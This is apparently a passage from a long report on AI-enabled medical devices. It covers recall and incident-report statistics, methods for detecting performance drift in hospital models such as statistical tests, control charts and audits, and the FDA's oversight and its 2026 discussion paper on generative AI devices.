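*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The analysis adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware. If manufacturers of scanners and other machines are less likely to publish clinical studies,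 some of the difference may be due to hardware rather than a lack of validation.

The timing of recalls suggests that most come from faults present at release. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. If gradual degradation often led to recalls, the rate would probably not fall so steadily. But a slow decline that nobody measures can't lead to a recall, and five years is short compared with the decade over which the predictions of a model like EuroSCORE drifted.

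### Why the recall counts differ

Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices and 182 recalls, whereas Ren and colleagues found 43 recalled devices. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls.

| | Devices studied | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorised by August 2024 | Devices with at least one recall | 43 |
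| Lee and colleagues | 950, checked in November 2024 | Devices with at least one recall | 60 |
| Lee and colleagues | The same 950 | Each pairing of a recall number with a device | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, authorised by March 2024 through the usual clearance process | Recalls, sorted by cause | 162 |

Most of the gap between 43 and 182 comes from the unit of counting. Ren and colleagues count each recalled device once, while Lee and colleagues count each pairing of a device with a recall, so a device with four recalls adds one to the first total and four to the second. A single faulty program used in five scanners makes five pairings when one recall number covers them all, so the total of 182 does not represent 182 separate faults.

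The gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues had 47 more devices and checked the records later. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which leaves out any recalls made after its researchers collected their data. The two teams may also have matched recalls to devices differently. By either count, manufacturers have recalled about one AI device in 20.

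All three counts leave out repairs that manufacturers do not call recalls. Lee and colleagues note, among other exclusions, that they could not include ordinary software updates. If a company finds that its model has become less accurate and releases a retrained version without a recall, the problem never appears in these statistics.

### Do conventional faults really dominate?

There is a good case for taking the reports at face value. Machines with motors and X-ray tubes break down, and manufacturers recall them several times as often as standalone software. MAUDE can also record wrong output, as in the reports of misidentified microbes. If hospital models often made serious mistakes, one might expect at least a few hundred reports by now.

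But that expectation holds only if somebody can connect a patient's injury with the model. The 100 hospitals in the earlier example, each with 20 more missed patients a year, might send no reports. By contrast, if an X-ray arm hits one patient, everyone in the room knows what happened and which machine did it.

Reuters mentions an AI ultrasound program that allegedly labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. An operator can see that kind of mistake on the screen. As with the microbes and the glucose readings, the mistake reached the FDA because one person could recognise it from a single case.

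The causes of recalls also suggest that reports miss a lot of wrong output. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls (60%) to diagnostic or measurement errors, and only 14 to physical hazards. Only 9% of the 266 MAUDE reports concerned algorithm errors. Part of this difference must come from the devices and categories themselves, because a measurement error can result from a badly calibrated sensor as well as a bad model. But manufacturers can compare results from many hospitals, so they are likely to find more such errors than individual doctors do.

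Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers attributed 42% of recalls of AI devices to software design, compared with 7% of recalls of all other devices cleared through the same process. Other software-related devices, at 32%, are a fairer comparison, because the 7% figure includes many products with no software, such as simple surgical tools.

The recall cause "software design" could cover an ordinary coding error or a model that was never accurate for some patients. None of the 42 cause categories clearly describes a model that no longer suits its patients. The closest by name, "software in the use environment", accounts for 93 recalls of other devices but none of the 162 recalls of AI devices. In 37 of those 162 recalls, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause.

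The reports give good reason to think that hardware faults are common in AI devices. But they are weak evidence that models rarely fail, because the database would contain much the same reports if models failed often. Researchers who compared models' output with patients' outcomes, as they did with Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, have sometimes found serious errors that had prompted few complaints. Such studies do not show how often models fail either, since researchers may choose models they already suspect. A fair estimate would require testing a random sample of the models in use.

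### Numbers without a denominator

To compare the safety of two devices, a researcher needs to know how often hospitals use each one. The MAUDE database contains the number of reports but not the number of scans, operations or predictions, so a researcher can't tell from it whether ten reports came from a thousand scans or a million.

A large number of reports can be a good sign. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of the microbe system and the glucose monitor may appear so often because they take their reporting duties seriously. A patient-monitoring platform called WAVE had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it recurred.

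*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 incident reports for 36 of 691 AI devices, which leaves 95% with none. Some of these devices may be very safe. Others may have few users, or faults that nobody has noticed. A regulator can't tell which without knowing how many patients each device has been used on and how often anyone checked its output.

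People also fail to report faults they could have noticed. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of such reports, gives three reasons why staff under-report problems with medical devices in general. They may not realise that a device contributed to the harm, may not know how to report it, or may work where people don't usually report problems. Training and simpler forms would help with the last two, but would do little when a nurse has no reason to suspect that a sepsis score is wrong.

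### Models that never enter the database

MAUDE covers medical devices, but hospitals use many models that the FDA has never reviewed as devices. A risk score that a hospital built itself, or that came with its record system, may have no FDA clearance and may not appear on the agency's list of AI devices.

Researchers' search methods widen this gap. All of these studies started with lists of FDA-authorised AI devices and then looked for matching reports or recalls. Even if a nurse had sent MAUDE a report about a model her hospital had built, none of them would have found it. These studies therefore can't show whether unlisted models are safer or more dangerous than listed ones.

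General-purpose chatbots are outside the system too. Clinicians increasingly use them, but regulators do not treat them as medical devices. ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical technology and investigates safety problems, ranked their misuse first in its yearly list of hazards (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, 2026). ECRI asked one chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current safely out of the body during surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could cause burns. If a nurse followed that advice and a patient was burned, the report to the FDA would probably name the surgical equipment and might not mention the chatbot.

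### ECRI's reporting network for AI errors

ECRI has run a free and confidential reporting network for problems with medical technology since 1972. On August 25, 2026, ECRI announced that the network would explicitly accept reports of suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI noted that health care had no central system for tracking how often AI tools give incorrect or misleading output.

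The network could fill some of MAUDE's gaps. It accepts reports about any AI tool, so a hospital can report a model that is not a device. ECRI's staff investigate each report and contact the person who sent it, so they can ask for a missing date, location or software version. But the network still depends on somebody suspecting an error, and it doesn't count how often hospitals use each tool.

Most of the 124 respondents to a survey that ECRI published with the announcement were in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, yet 35% were unsure whether they had come across AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Another 31% said they had, and 34% said they had not. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, and people who had seen errors may have been more likely to answer it,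 so these percentages are not a good estimate for all hospitals.

ECRI has also begun work on a system that does not depend on anyone reporting an error. In December 2026, it announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals. It plans to analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals and publish the results in an online tool, and it expects to keep recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The data could supply the denominators that MAUDE lacks, at least for the devices and hospitals that take part.

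## Can monitoring catch degradation in time?

A hospital can detect a failed laboratory connection within hours and a sudden jump in a model's scores within days. A slow fall in sensitivity can take months to detect, because the hospital must first collect enough confirmed diagnoses. It can monitor the inputs and scores in the meantime, but these often change harmlessly.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
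|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Rules for each data field | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Statistical comparison with reference data | Data from a period when the model worked well | A change in risk among patients who look the same as before |
| Tracking scores and alert rates | A log of the model's output | Errors that cancel out, or that leave the scores unchanged |
| Performance estimates without ground truth | Calibrated scores, or old cases with known outcomes | A loss of calibration, or a change of an unexpected kind |
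| Control charts on confirmed outcomes | Prompt, reliable outcomes | Small declines, often for months |
| Fixed test cases | Stored cases and their earlier scores | Changes in patients or medical practice |
| Periodic audit | Clinical experts with time to study errors | Faults that arise between audits |

### Watching inputs and scores

An input check is a rule about one data field. A program might check that a lactate result is present, recent, in the right units and between 0 and 30. The check has to run before the software fills in missing values. In the earlier example, a broken laboratory connection gave every patient a lactate of 1, which would pass a range check. A program that counted orders without results would have caught the fault the same day.

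Statistical comparison can catch changes that break no rule. The hospital stores reference data from a period when the model performed well and compares recent patients with it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. For every value, it compares the share of patients below that value in the two groups and takes the largest gap. Suppose the largest gap is at a lactate of 2, with 60% of reference patients below it but only 45% of recent patients. With 100 patients in each group, a gap has to exceed about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so the test misses this 15-point change. With 1,000 in each group, the threshold falls to about 6 points, so the test detects it.

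Testing each input variable separately can miss a serious fault. If a software error attaches each patient's blood results to another patient's record, every variable keeps the same distribution even though nearly every patient has the wrong results. Such tests can also miss small changes. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to data on criminal defendants, and a test of age alone missed the change although the model's false-positive rate rose.

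Other tests compare whole patients or whole images. One of these, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how alike any two patients are and then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the groups come from the same population, the result is close to zero. To test whether the result is larger than chance would produce, the program shuffles patients between the two groups hundreds of times and recalculates it each time.

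A hospital can also apply these tests to the model's scores, or simply graph the daily number of alerts. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared tests on scores with tests on the images themselves, using chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by changing the mix of images. Tests on scores were better at detecting a change in how common the disease was. But with 250 mammography exams, tests on scores detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the tests on images detected at least 80%. Tests on scores also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the mix of men and women. With 1,000 images, the two kinds of test together detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every type.

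### Two false alarms a day

Suppose a hospital tests 40 inputs every day at the 5% level. Even when nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, so the hospital can expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the tests are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 87% of days. Real inputs are correlated, so the alarms will cluster, but the average will still be two a day.

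The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A hospital can also choose how many false alarms it will tolerate in a year and set the threshold to match. The table shows how the threshold affects detection of a real change, in which one input's average moves by 0.4 standard deviations and stays there. In this example, the hospital sees 50 patients a day and knows the old average exactly.

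| Significance level for each test | False alarms | Chance of detecting the change on a given day | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 a day | 81% | 1.2 days |
| 0.125% (5% divided by 40) | 18 a year | 35% | 2.9 days |
| 0.007% | 1 a year | 12% | 8 days |

Reducing false alarms from 730 to one a year delays detection by about a week, which most hospitals should accept. But if the change is half as large, the strictest daily test takes more than six months on average to detect it. Testing less often with more patients is then better. A test every two weeks on all 700 patients seen in that time would detect the smaller change 98% of the time, with only one false alarm a year.

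Very large samples cause a different problem by making trivial changes statistically significant. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, a test at the 5% level on about 12,500 patients will usually detect that the average age has risen by six months. The alarm is correct, but such a small change is unlikely to matter to any patient.

### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

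Some methods try to estimate a model's current accuracy without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. The simplest uses the model's own scores. In the first example of 1,000 patients, suppose the 170 patients with an alarm have an average score of 47% and the other 830 have an average of 2.4%. If the scores are calibrated, about 80 of the 170 and 20 of the 830 are ill. The alarm therefore catches about 80 of the 100 ill patients, a sensitivity of about 80%.

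This works only if the scores are calibrated, and calibration is often the first aspect of a model's performance to degrade. If every patient's true risk doubles but the scores stay the same, the hospital will calculate the same sensitivity and predictive value as before.

Another approach, importance weighting, uses past cases with known outcomes. If the share of patients over 80 has doubled, the hospital counts each past patient over 80 twice as heavily and recalculates the model's accuracy. This assumes that an 80-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before, and that the results still mean the same thing.

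Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when that assumption fails, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. When customers really became less active, importance weighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01 on average. When a simulated data fault set half the customers' activity to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of only 0.09.

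A hospital could make the same mistake if a failed laboratory connection makes lactate results look normal, because importance weighting will then treat the patients as healthier than they are.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a central line at the usual value and limits above and below. A point outside the limits suggests a sudden problem, while a long run of points on one side of the central line suggests a smaller, lasting change.

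If a model raises 300 alarms a month and 47% of them are usually true, chance alone will almost always keep the monthly figure between 38% and 56%, which are the limits three standard deviations either side of 47%. If the underlying rate falls to 30%, the monthly figure will almost certainly drop below the lower limit in the first month. If it falls to 42%, each month has only a 10% chance of falling below that limit, and the hospital has about an even chance of detecting the decline within seven months. The chart doesn't measure how many patients the model misses. To track that, the hospital needs confirmed cases among patients without an alarm, which can take from three months to more than a year to collect, according to the earlier calculation.

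Control charts work best when confirmation comes quickly. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes their use at a Dutch hospital to monitor software that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. Clinicians routinely correct these outlines. The monitoring system saved each outline before and after correction and measured the difference in four ways, so every patient's case produced a result during planning.

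In the first six months, the system compared 3,093 outlines and raised three kinds of alarm:

- It flagged 93 outlines that had needed an unusual amount of correction, mostly more than usual. Staff examined all 93 and traced 12 to human error.
- It flagged 16 runs of nine results on the same side of the central line. Four of these concerned the humerus, the bone of the upper arm, and all four came after an upgrade of the planning software. The other 12 were temporary.
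- It flagged one steady drift, in the outline of the brainstem, which did not last.

The charts successfully detected that the upgrade had made the humerus outlines worse in a clinically important way. But staff using the software noticed the problem at the same time, so the charts confirmed it without giving an earlier warning. The researchers did not test how many faults the system would miss. Some of the 12 temporary runs were probably chance, because nine results in a row will fall on the same side of the line by chance about once in every 256 sets of nine, and the hospital was running dozens of charts.

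The charts also depend on how carefully clinicians check the outlines. Clinicians accepted 79% of the left lung outlines unchanged. If they stop looking closely and accept more outlines, the charts will show an improvement.

### Fixed test cases and audits

A hospital can rerun the same test cases after every upgrade. If the model is locked, a single different score proves that something has changed, so no statistics are needed. Entering the cases as test patients in a copy of the record system is best because it also tests the input processing. Feeding stored numbers straight into the model would miss a new drug code or a change of units. Rerunning the cases cannot show whether the model still suits the hospital's current patients.

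An audit is a slower and broader examination of how a model fails. Liu and colleagues propose a medical algorithmic audit, adapted from a general method for auditing AI, with five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. For a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, the auditors might first write down the model's purpose and the harm its errors could do. They would then map everything that could contribute to an error, from the X-ray machine to the doctor who reads the result, and collect the relevant documents. Finally, they would test the model and decide what to change.

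Liu and colleagues suggest three kinds of test. In exploratory error analysis, auditors look for patterns in the model's mistakes. In subgroup testing, they measure its accuracy separately for different kinds of patient. In adversarial testing, they try to make it fail. Liu and colleagues also use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and deciding which to deal with first. They warn that different people can get different results from this analysis and that the list will never be complete.

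Unlike most of the automatic methods, an audit can find a model that is right for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues give the example of software that recognises skin cancer from the marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Its measured accuracy might be excellent, but they count its reliance on the marks as an error even when the diagnosis is correct, because the software is likely to fail on moles without them.

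Hospital staff can audit a model even if they cannot change it. They may find that errors come from poor images or from using the model on the wrong patients, which they can fix themselves. An audit also gives the hospital a baseline error rate and lets it decide in advance at what point it will stop using the model.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hospital could detect harmful data shifts without data on patient outcomes and update its model in response. The study used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, the model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports, to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks.

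The researchers first compared several detection methods on artificial faults, such as random noise and swapped inputs. The best method ran data from reference and recent patients through a model and compared the two sets of outputs using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The researchers then applied this method to real differences between patients, hospitals and periods.

It detected shifts among patients under 65 and among those admitted from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals, but not between men and women. It also detected changes in how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) one hospital carried out. These changes lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and the change in BNP testing lowered it by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. Two hospitals' move to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose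 heart attacks, caused no detectable shift.

The choice of period can determine whether monitoring detects a shift. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

They then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020 and retrained the model when the detector found a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model locked. The best results came from updating every 120 days with the previous 60 days of data. Longer training caused the model to lose what it had learned from earlier patients.

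The paper reports that the updates raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with the locked model during the pandemic (standard deviation 0.02, P = 0.007). This is hard to believe, because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model's would have been at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Yet the paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model on five groups of diagnoses, and training on data from more hospitals raised the AUC by only 0.04 or 0.05. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much it helped.

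The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months they used to measure the benefit, which would overstate it. They worked with past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. The detector didn't need outcomes, but retraining did, and the hospitals knew within two weeks whether a patient had died. A breast screening service could detect a shift just as quickly, but it might wait two years for the outcomes it needs to retrain its model.

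### When a shift does no harm

Most of these methods measure whether the data have changed, but a hospital needs to know whether its model has become worse. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), monitored a model on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. When COVID-19 arrived, the detector found a shift after a delay, but the model's average AUC hardly changed.

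Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the data as well as performance, because an alarm can prompt them to test the model again. That makes sense when confirming diagnoses is expensive. But the same result means the alarm was a poor sign of lower accuracy, at least by the average AUC. The method also needed a lot of data. With 500 images, it missed even a large increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it detected the change only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

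A shift in the input data can even make a model more accurate. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that had learned to predict income from US census data on men was 9.5 percentage points more accurate for women, probably because women's incomes in the 1994 data were easier to predict. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) calls input shift in tissue slides an "unsigned" measure because its size doesn't show whether performance has suffered.

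Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two chest X-ray models. Each model first turns an image into 1,024 numbers and then calculates its results from them. Because there are far more numbers than results, the numbers can be changed without changing any result. They made six such changes. A monitor that tracked a summary of the numbers raised an alarm for all six, and a monitor that tracked the results raised none.

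They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise or rotating them. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of results in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of harm when they defined harm as a rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what actually happened. A measure based on the 1,024 numbers was the best predictor when they defined harm as a loss of AUC. Neither model met the study's minimum standard of accuracy, so the researchers make no claims about clinical use.

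Hospitals should monitor outcomes as well as scores. A new treatment can lower patients' real risk without changing the inputs or the scores, and hospitals can detect that only from outcomes.

Several methods from 2026 are designed to measure harm more directly. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates a shift, such as a different scanner, on images with known diagnoses and measures how the model's performance changes. On chest X-rays, the simulated changes in performance closely matched those on real images (correlation 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method). The simulation was less accurate at ranking the changes from mildest to worst (rank correlation 0.49). The effects of changes in the mix of patients were also harder to predict than the effects of changing scanners.

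*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that tracks a model's average error over time and raises an alarm only when the error has clearly risen above an accepted level, with a limit on the chance of a false alarm. A hospital could do something similar by confirming the diagnoses of a small random sample of patients. Suppose an automatic estimate puts the model's error rate at 10%. If staff check 200 patients, for whom the automatic estimate was 20 errors, and find 30, the hospital can correct its overall estimate to about 15%. With a sample of 200, that figure is still uncertain by several percentage points.

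### Choosing a remedy

If a data feed is broken, the hospital should repair it and not change the model. When several feeds have problems, the size of a fault is a poor guide to its urgency. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of inputs may hardly matter, while a short delay in another input can do serious damage. They propose reproducing the fault on old data with known outcomes. A hospital could delete half the lactate results from last year's records, run the model again and see how many more patients with sepsis it misses.

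If the inputs are sound and the model still ranks patients well, but the risks it predicts are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. Recalibration changes only one or two numbers, so it takes far less data than retraining. When only the prevalence has changed, the developer can recalibrate without outcome data by estimating the new prevalence from the model's scores and applying the same correction to every patient's odds, as described earlier.

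This shortcut can backfire. Suppose the model in the 1,000-patient example starts to raise 240 alarms instead of 170, as it would if the share of ill patients rose from 10% to 20%. That rise would change the odds of illness from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, so the developer multiplies every patient's odds by 2.25, which turns a score of 20% into 36%.

But a new scanner that inflates the scores of healthy patients could produce the same 240 alarms. The share of ill patients would still be 10%, and a patient with a score of 20% might have a real risk of 12%. The correction would raise that score to 36%, three times the real risk, and cause even more false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that mistaking covariate shift for prevalence shift can drastically worsen calibration, though they did not measure the effect.

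They propose a test to tell a change in prevalence from a change in the images. When the program detects a shift, it estimates the new prevalence from the scores and resamples the reference images to match, so that 20% show the disease. If the recent images look like the adjusted reference images, the cause is prevalence. If they still look different, the images have changed, and a further test on the scores shows whether prevalence has changed as well. With 500 images, the test correctly identified prevalence shift 85% of the time and a change of scanner 89% of the time. When both happened together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

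The test can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and it isn't designed to detect concept shift. A hospital that can confirm even a few hundred diagnoses should do so before recalibrating. In the example, the hospital would find that about 10% of patients were ill, not 20%.

Retraining suits a model whose ranking has deteriorated because the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. It needs the most data and carries the risks described earlier, such as forgetting and learning from patients already affected by the old model's alerts. The hospital also has to validate the retrained model before using it.

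If the degradation began with a new model version, rolling back to the old one is usually the fastest fix. Rolling back won't help if the patient population has changed, and it may fail if the data feeds changed at the same time as the model, because the old version may not read the new codes correctly.

Switching a model off is the right choice when its output is misleading and nobody can fix it quickly. The hospital then loses the true alerts along with the false ones, so it needs another way to find the patients the model would have correctly flagged. Staff who have relied on the alerts for years may not go back to their old checks unless someone tells them the model is off.

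### Monitoring in practice

Few published methods for monitoring machine-learning systems have been evaluated in live use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources from all industries, of which 78 described an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Much of the monitoring is now automated, but people still do much of the work of setting up the monitors, investigating alarms and deciding what to do. Naveed and colleagues also describe an earlier review of health care, which found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring performance.

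Staff time is likely to be a large part of the cost. Suppose each alarm takes half an hour to investigate. If a model raised two false alarms a day, staff would spend 365 hours a year investigating them. For 20 such models, they would spend 7,300 hours, the work of about four full-time employees. If each model raised only one false alarm a year, they would spend ten hours on all 20.

Confirming outcomes can take more time than investigating alarms. In the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% required 4,300 patients with known outcomes. If a clinician needs five minutes to review each record, one check of one model takes about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A program can do most of this work when the outcome is already recorded reliably, as death in hospital usually is.

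Hospitals have often relied on staff to notice problems instead, as the earlier survey about faulty alerts showed. The Dutch radiotherapy department also relied on staff, along with less consistent checks, until it introduced its charts.

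## Who has to watch for these failures and correct them?

Every monitoring method needs someone to run the checks, confirm the diagnoses and decide what to change. These jobs are hard to assign because the people who could notice a failure often can't repair it. In the Scottish mammography study, information stored with the screening service's images showed that a software upgrade had caused the jump in recalls, but the manufacturer had to calculate the new thresholds.

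### Who has the data and who can act

| | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and test data, complaints from many hospitals | The model, its recommended threshold and its instructions |
| Supplier of an underlying language model | When and how that model changes | The underlying model and how long old versions stay available |
| Hospital | Inputs, scores, later diagnoses, dates of equipment changes | Data feeds, some settings, and whether the tool is switched on |
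| Clinician | One patient at a time, in detail | That patient's care |
| Regulator | Marketing applications, incident reports, recalls | The conditions under which a company may sell the product |

The hospital is best placed to detect a decline because it has both the model's scores and the patients' diagnoses, but many hospitals are too small to do it alone. The hospital in the earlier calculation saw 50 patients a day, one of them ill, and needed 86 days to collect enough confirmed cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A hospital a tenth of that size would need more than two years.

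If 100 of these small hospitals sent their results to the developer, together they would reach the same total of 86 cases in about nine days. But developers often don't receive patients' diagnoses, and the hospitals would first have to agree on privacy terms and a common definition of the disease. The pooled figure could also hide a fault at a single hospital.

A hospital can repair a broken laboratory connection or update a drug code itself. It usually can't retrain a commercial model, so it depends on the developer when the model no longer suits its patients.

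Clinicians can overrule a tool, but requiring them to review its output doesn't guarantee that they will catch its errors. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, who gave the example of a hospital that has a clinician glance at every X-ray the software reads but doesn't know how often those glances catch a serious error. Schabacker also wants hospitals to settle, before they install a tool, who can override it immediately, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides when it is safe to switch back on.

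### Which decision support is a device in the United States

The FDA's powers depend on whether the software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
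3. It supports a health care professional's decisions, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition. A medication alert that names the two interacting drugs and cites their labels will usually meet all four. The FDA revised its guidance on the conditions in January 2026, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the professional's ability to evaluate the output independently is still a factor. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this test because staff have no time to review its reasoning, so a sepsis alarm is likely to be a device. The revision also relaxed the rules slightly, and the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device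 requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition is sensible for catching a bad recommendation for one patient, but it is a poor predictor of which models will lose integrity. A transparent risk score can be exempt from FDA oversight and still drift as badly as an opaque score that the FDA regulates.

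The boundary is even less clear for generative AI, which produces new text or images. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says medtech companies have mostly avoided testing that boundary and are focusing on administrative tools and other uses that do not trigger device rules. By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none used generative AI.

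### Permission to update a device

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new FDA review. This requirement discourages manufacturers from fixing a model that has slowly become less accurate, because each correction could require another application.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. It describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

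A mammography program's plan might allow the manufacturer to recalculate the threshold whenever an X-ray machine gets new software. The plan could specify how many images the manufacturer must use and how accurate the result must be. In the Scottish case, such a plan would have saved the time needed for a regulatory review, but the manufacturer would still have had to wait for enough new images of cancers.

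A plan permits updates but does not by itself show when a model needs one. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a similar gap in the FDA's quality rules. The rules require new checks when a device's design changes after release, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without any distinct change. A locked model's performance may also drift this way when its patients change.

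### What the FDA asks about performance after sale

The FDA requires makers of AI devices to report incidents, but it has no general rule that they must regularly measure the devices' accuracy in hospitals. In September 2025, it asked for advice on how to measure this. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* lists questions about detecting and responding to changes in performance, ensuring data quality and involving people in oversight.

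The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, replied in December. It wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and address hospitals' lack of resources and infrastructure, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk Based Oversight AI Enabled Medical Devices*. The request about resources and infrastructure matters most for small hospitals. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres such as hers already scrutinise their AI tools closely, but a hospital with no data scientists can't simply copy them.

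### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing devices before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers.

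The paper sorts functions of generative AI devices by risk on two axes. The first is how much the software does, which ranges from giving information without recommending anything, to directing someone to take an action, to taking the action itself under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that explains a test result would usually rank low on the first axis, and software that prescribes a drug by itself would rank high.

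Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Less supervision makes a wrong output more likely to hurt someone, but the probability of harm also depends on how often the output is wrong. A supervised tool that makes many errors could hurt more patients than an autonomous one that makes few.

A conversation can also move along the first axis, as when a chatbot begins by explaining chest pain to a patient and ends by telling him to stay at home. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over whole, realistic conversations. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how these levels relate to the three existing classes of medical device.

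For testing before sale, the paper discusses a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Testers cannot cover every question that someone might type into a generative AI device, so they would test whether it has the abilities its job requires. The assessment has two parts:

- **Benchmarking** uses reusable tests, without real patient care, to measure clinical knowledge, analytical ability and safe behaviour.
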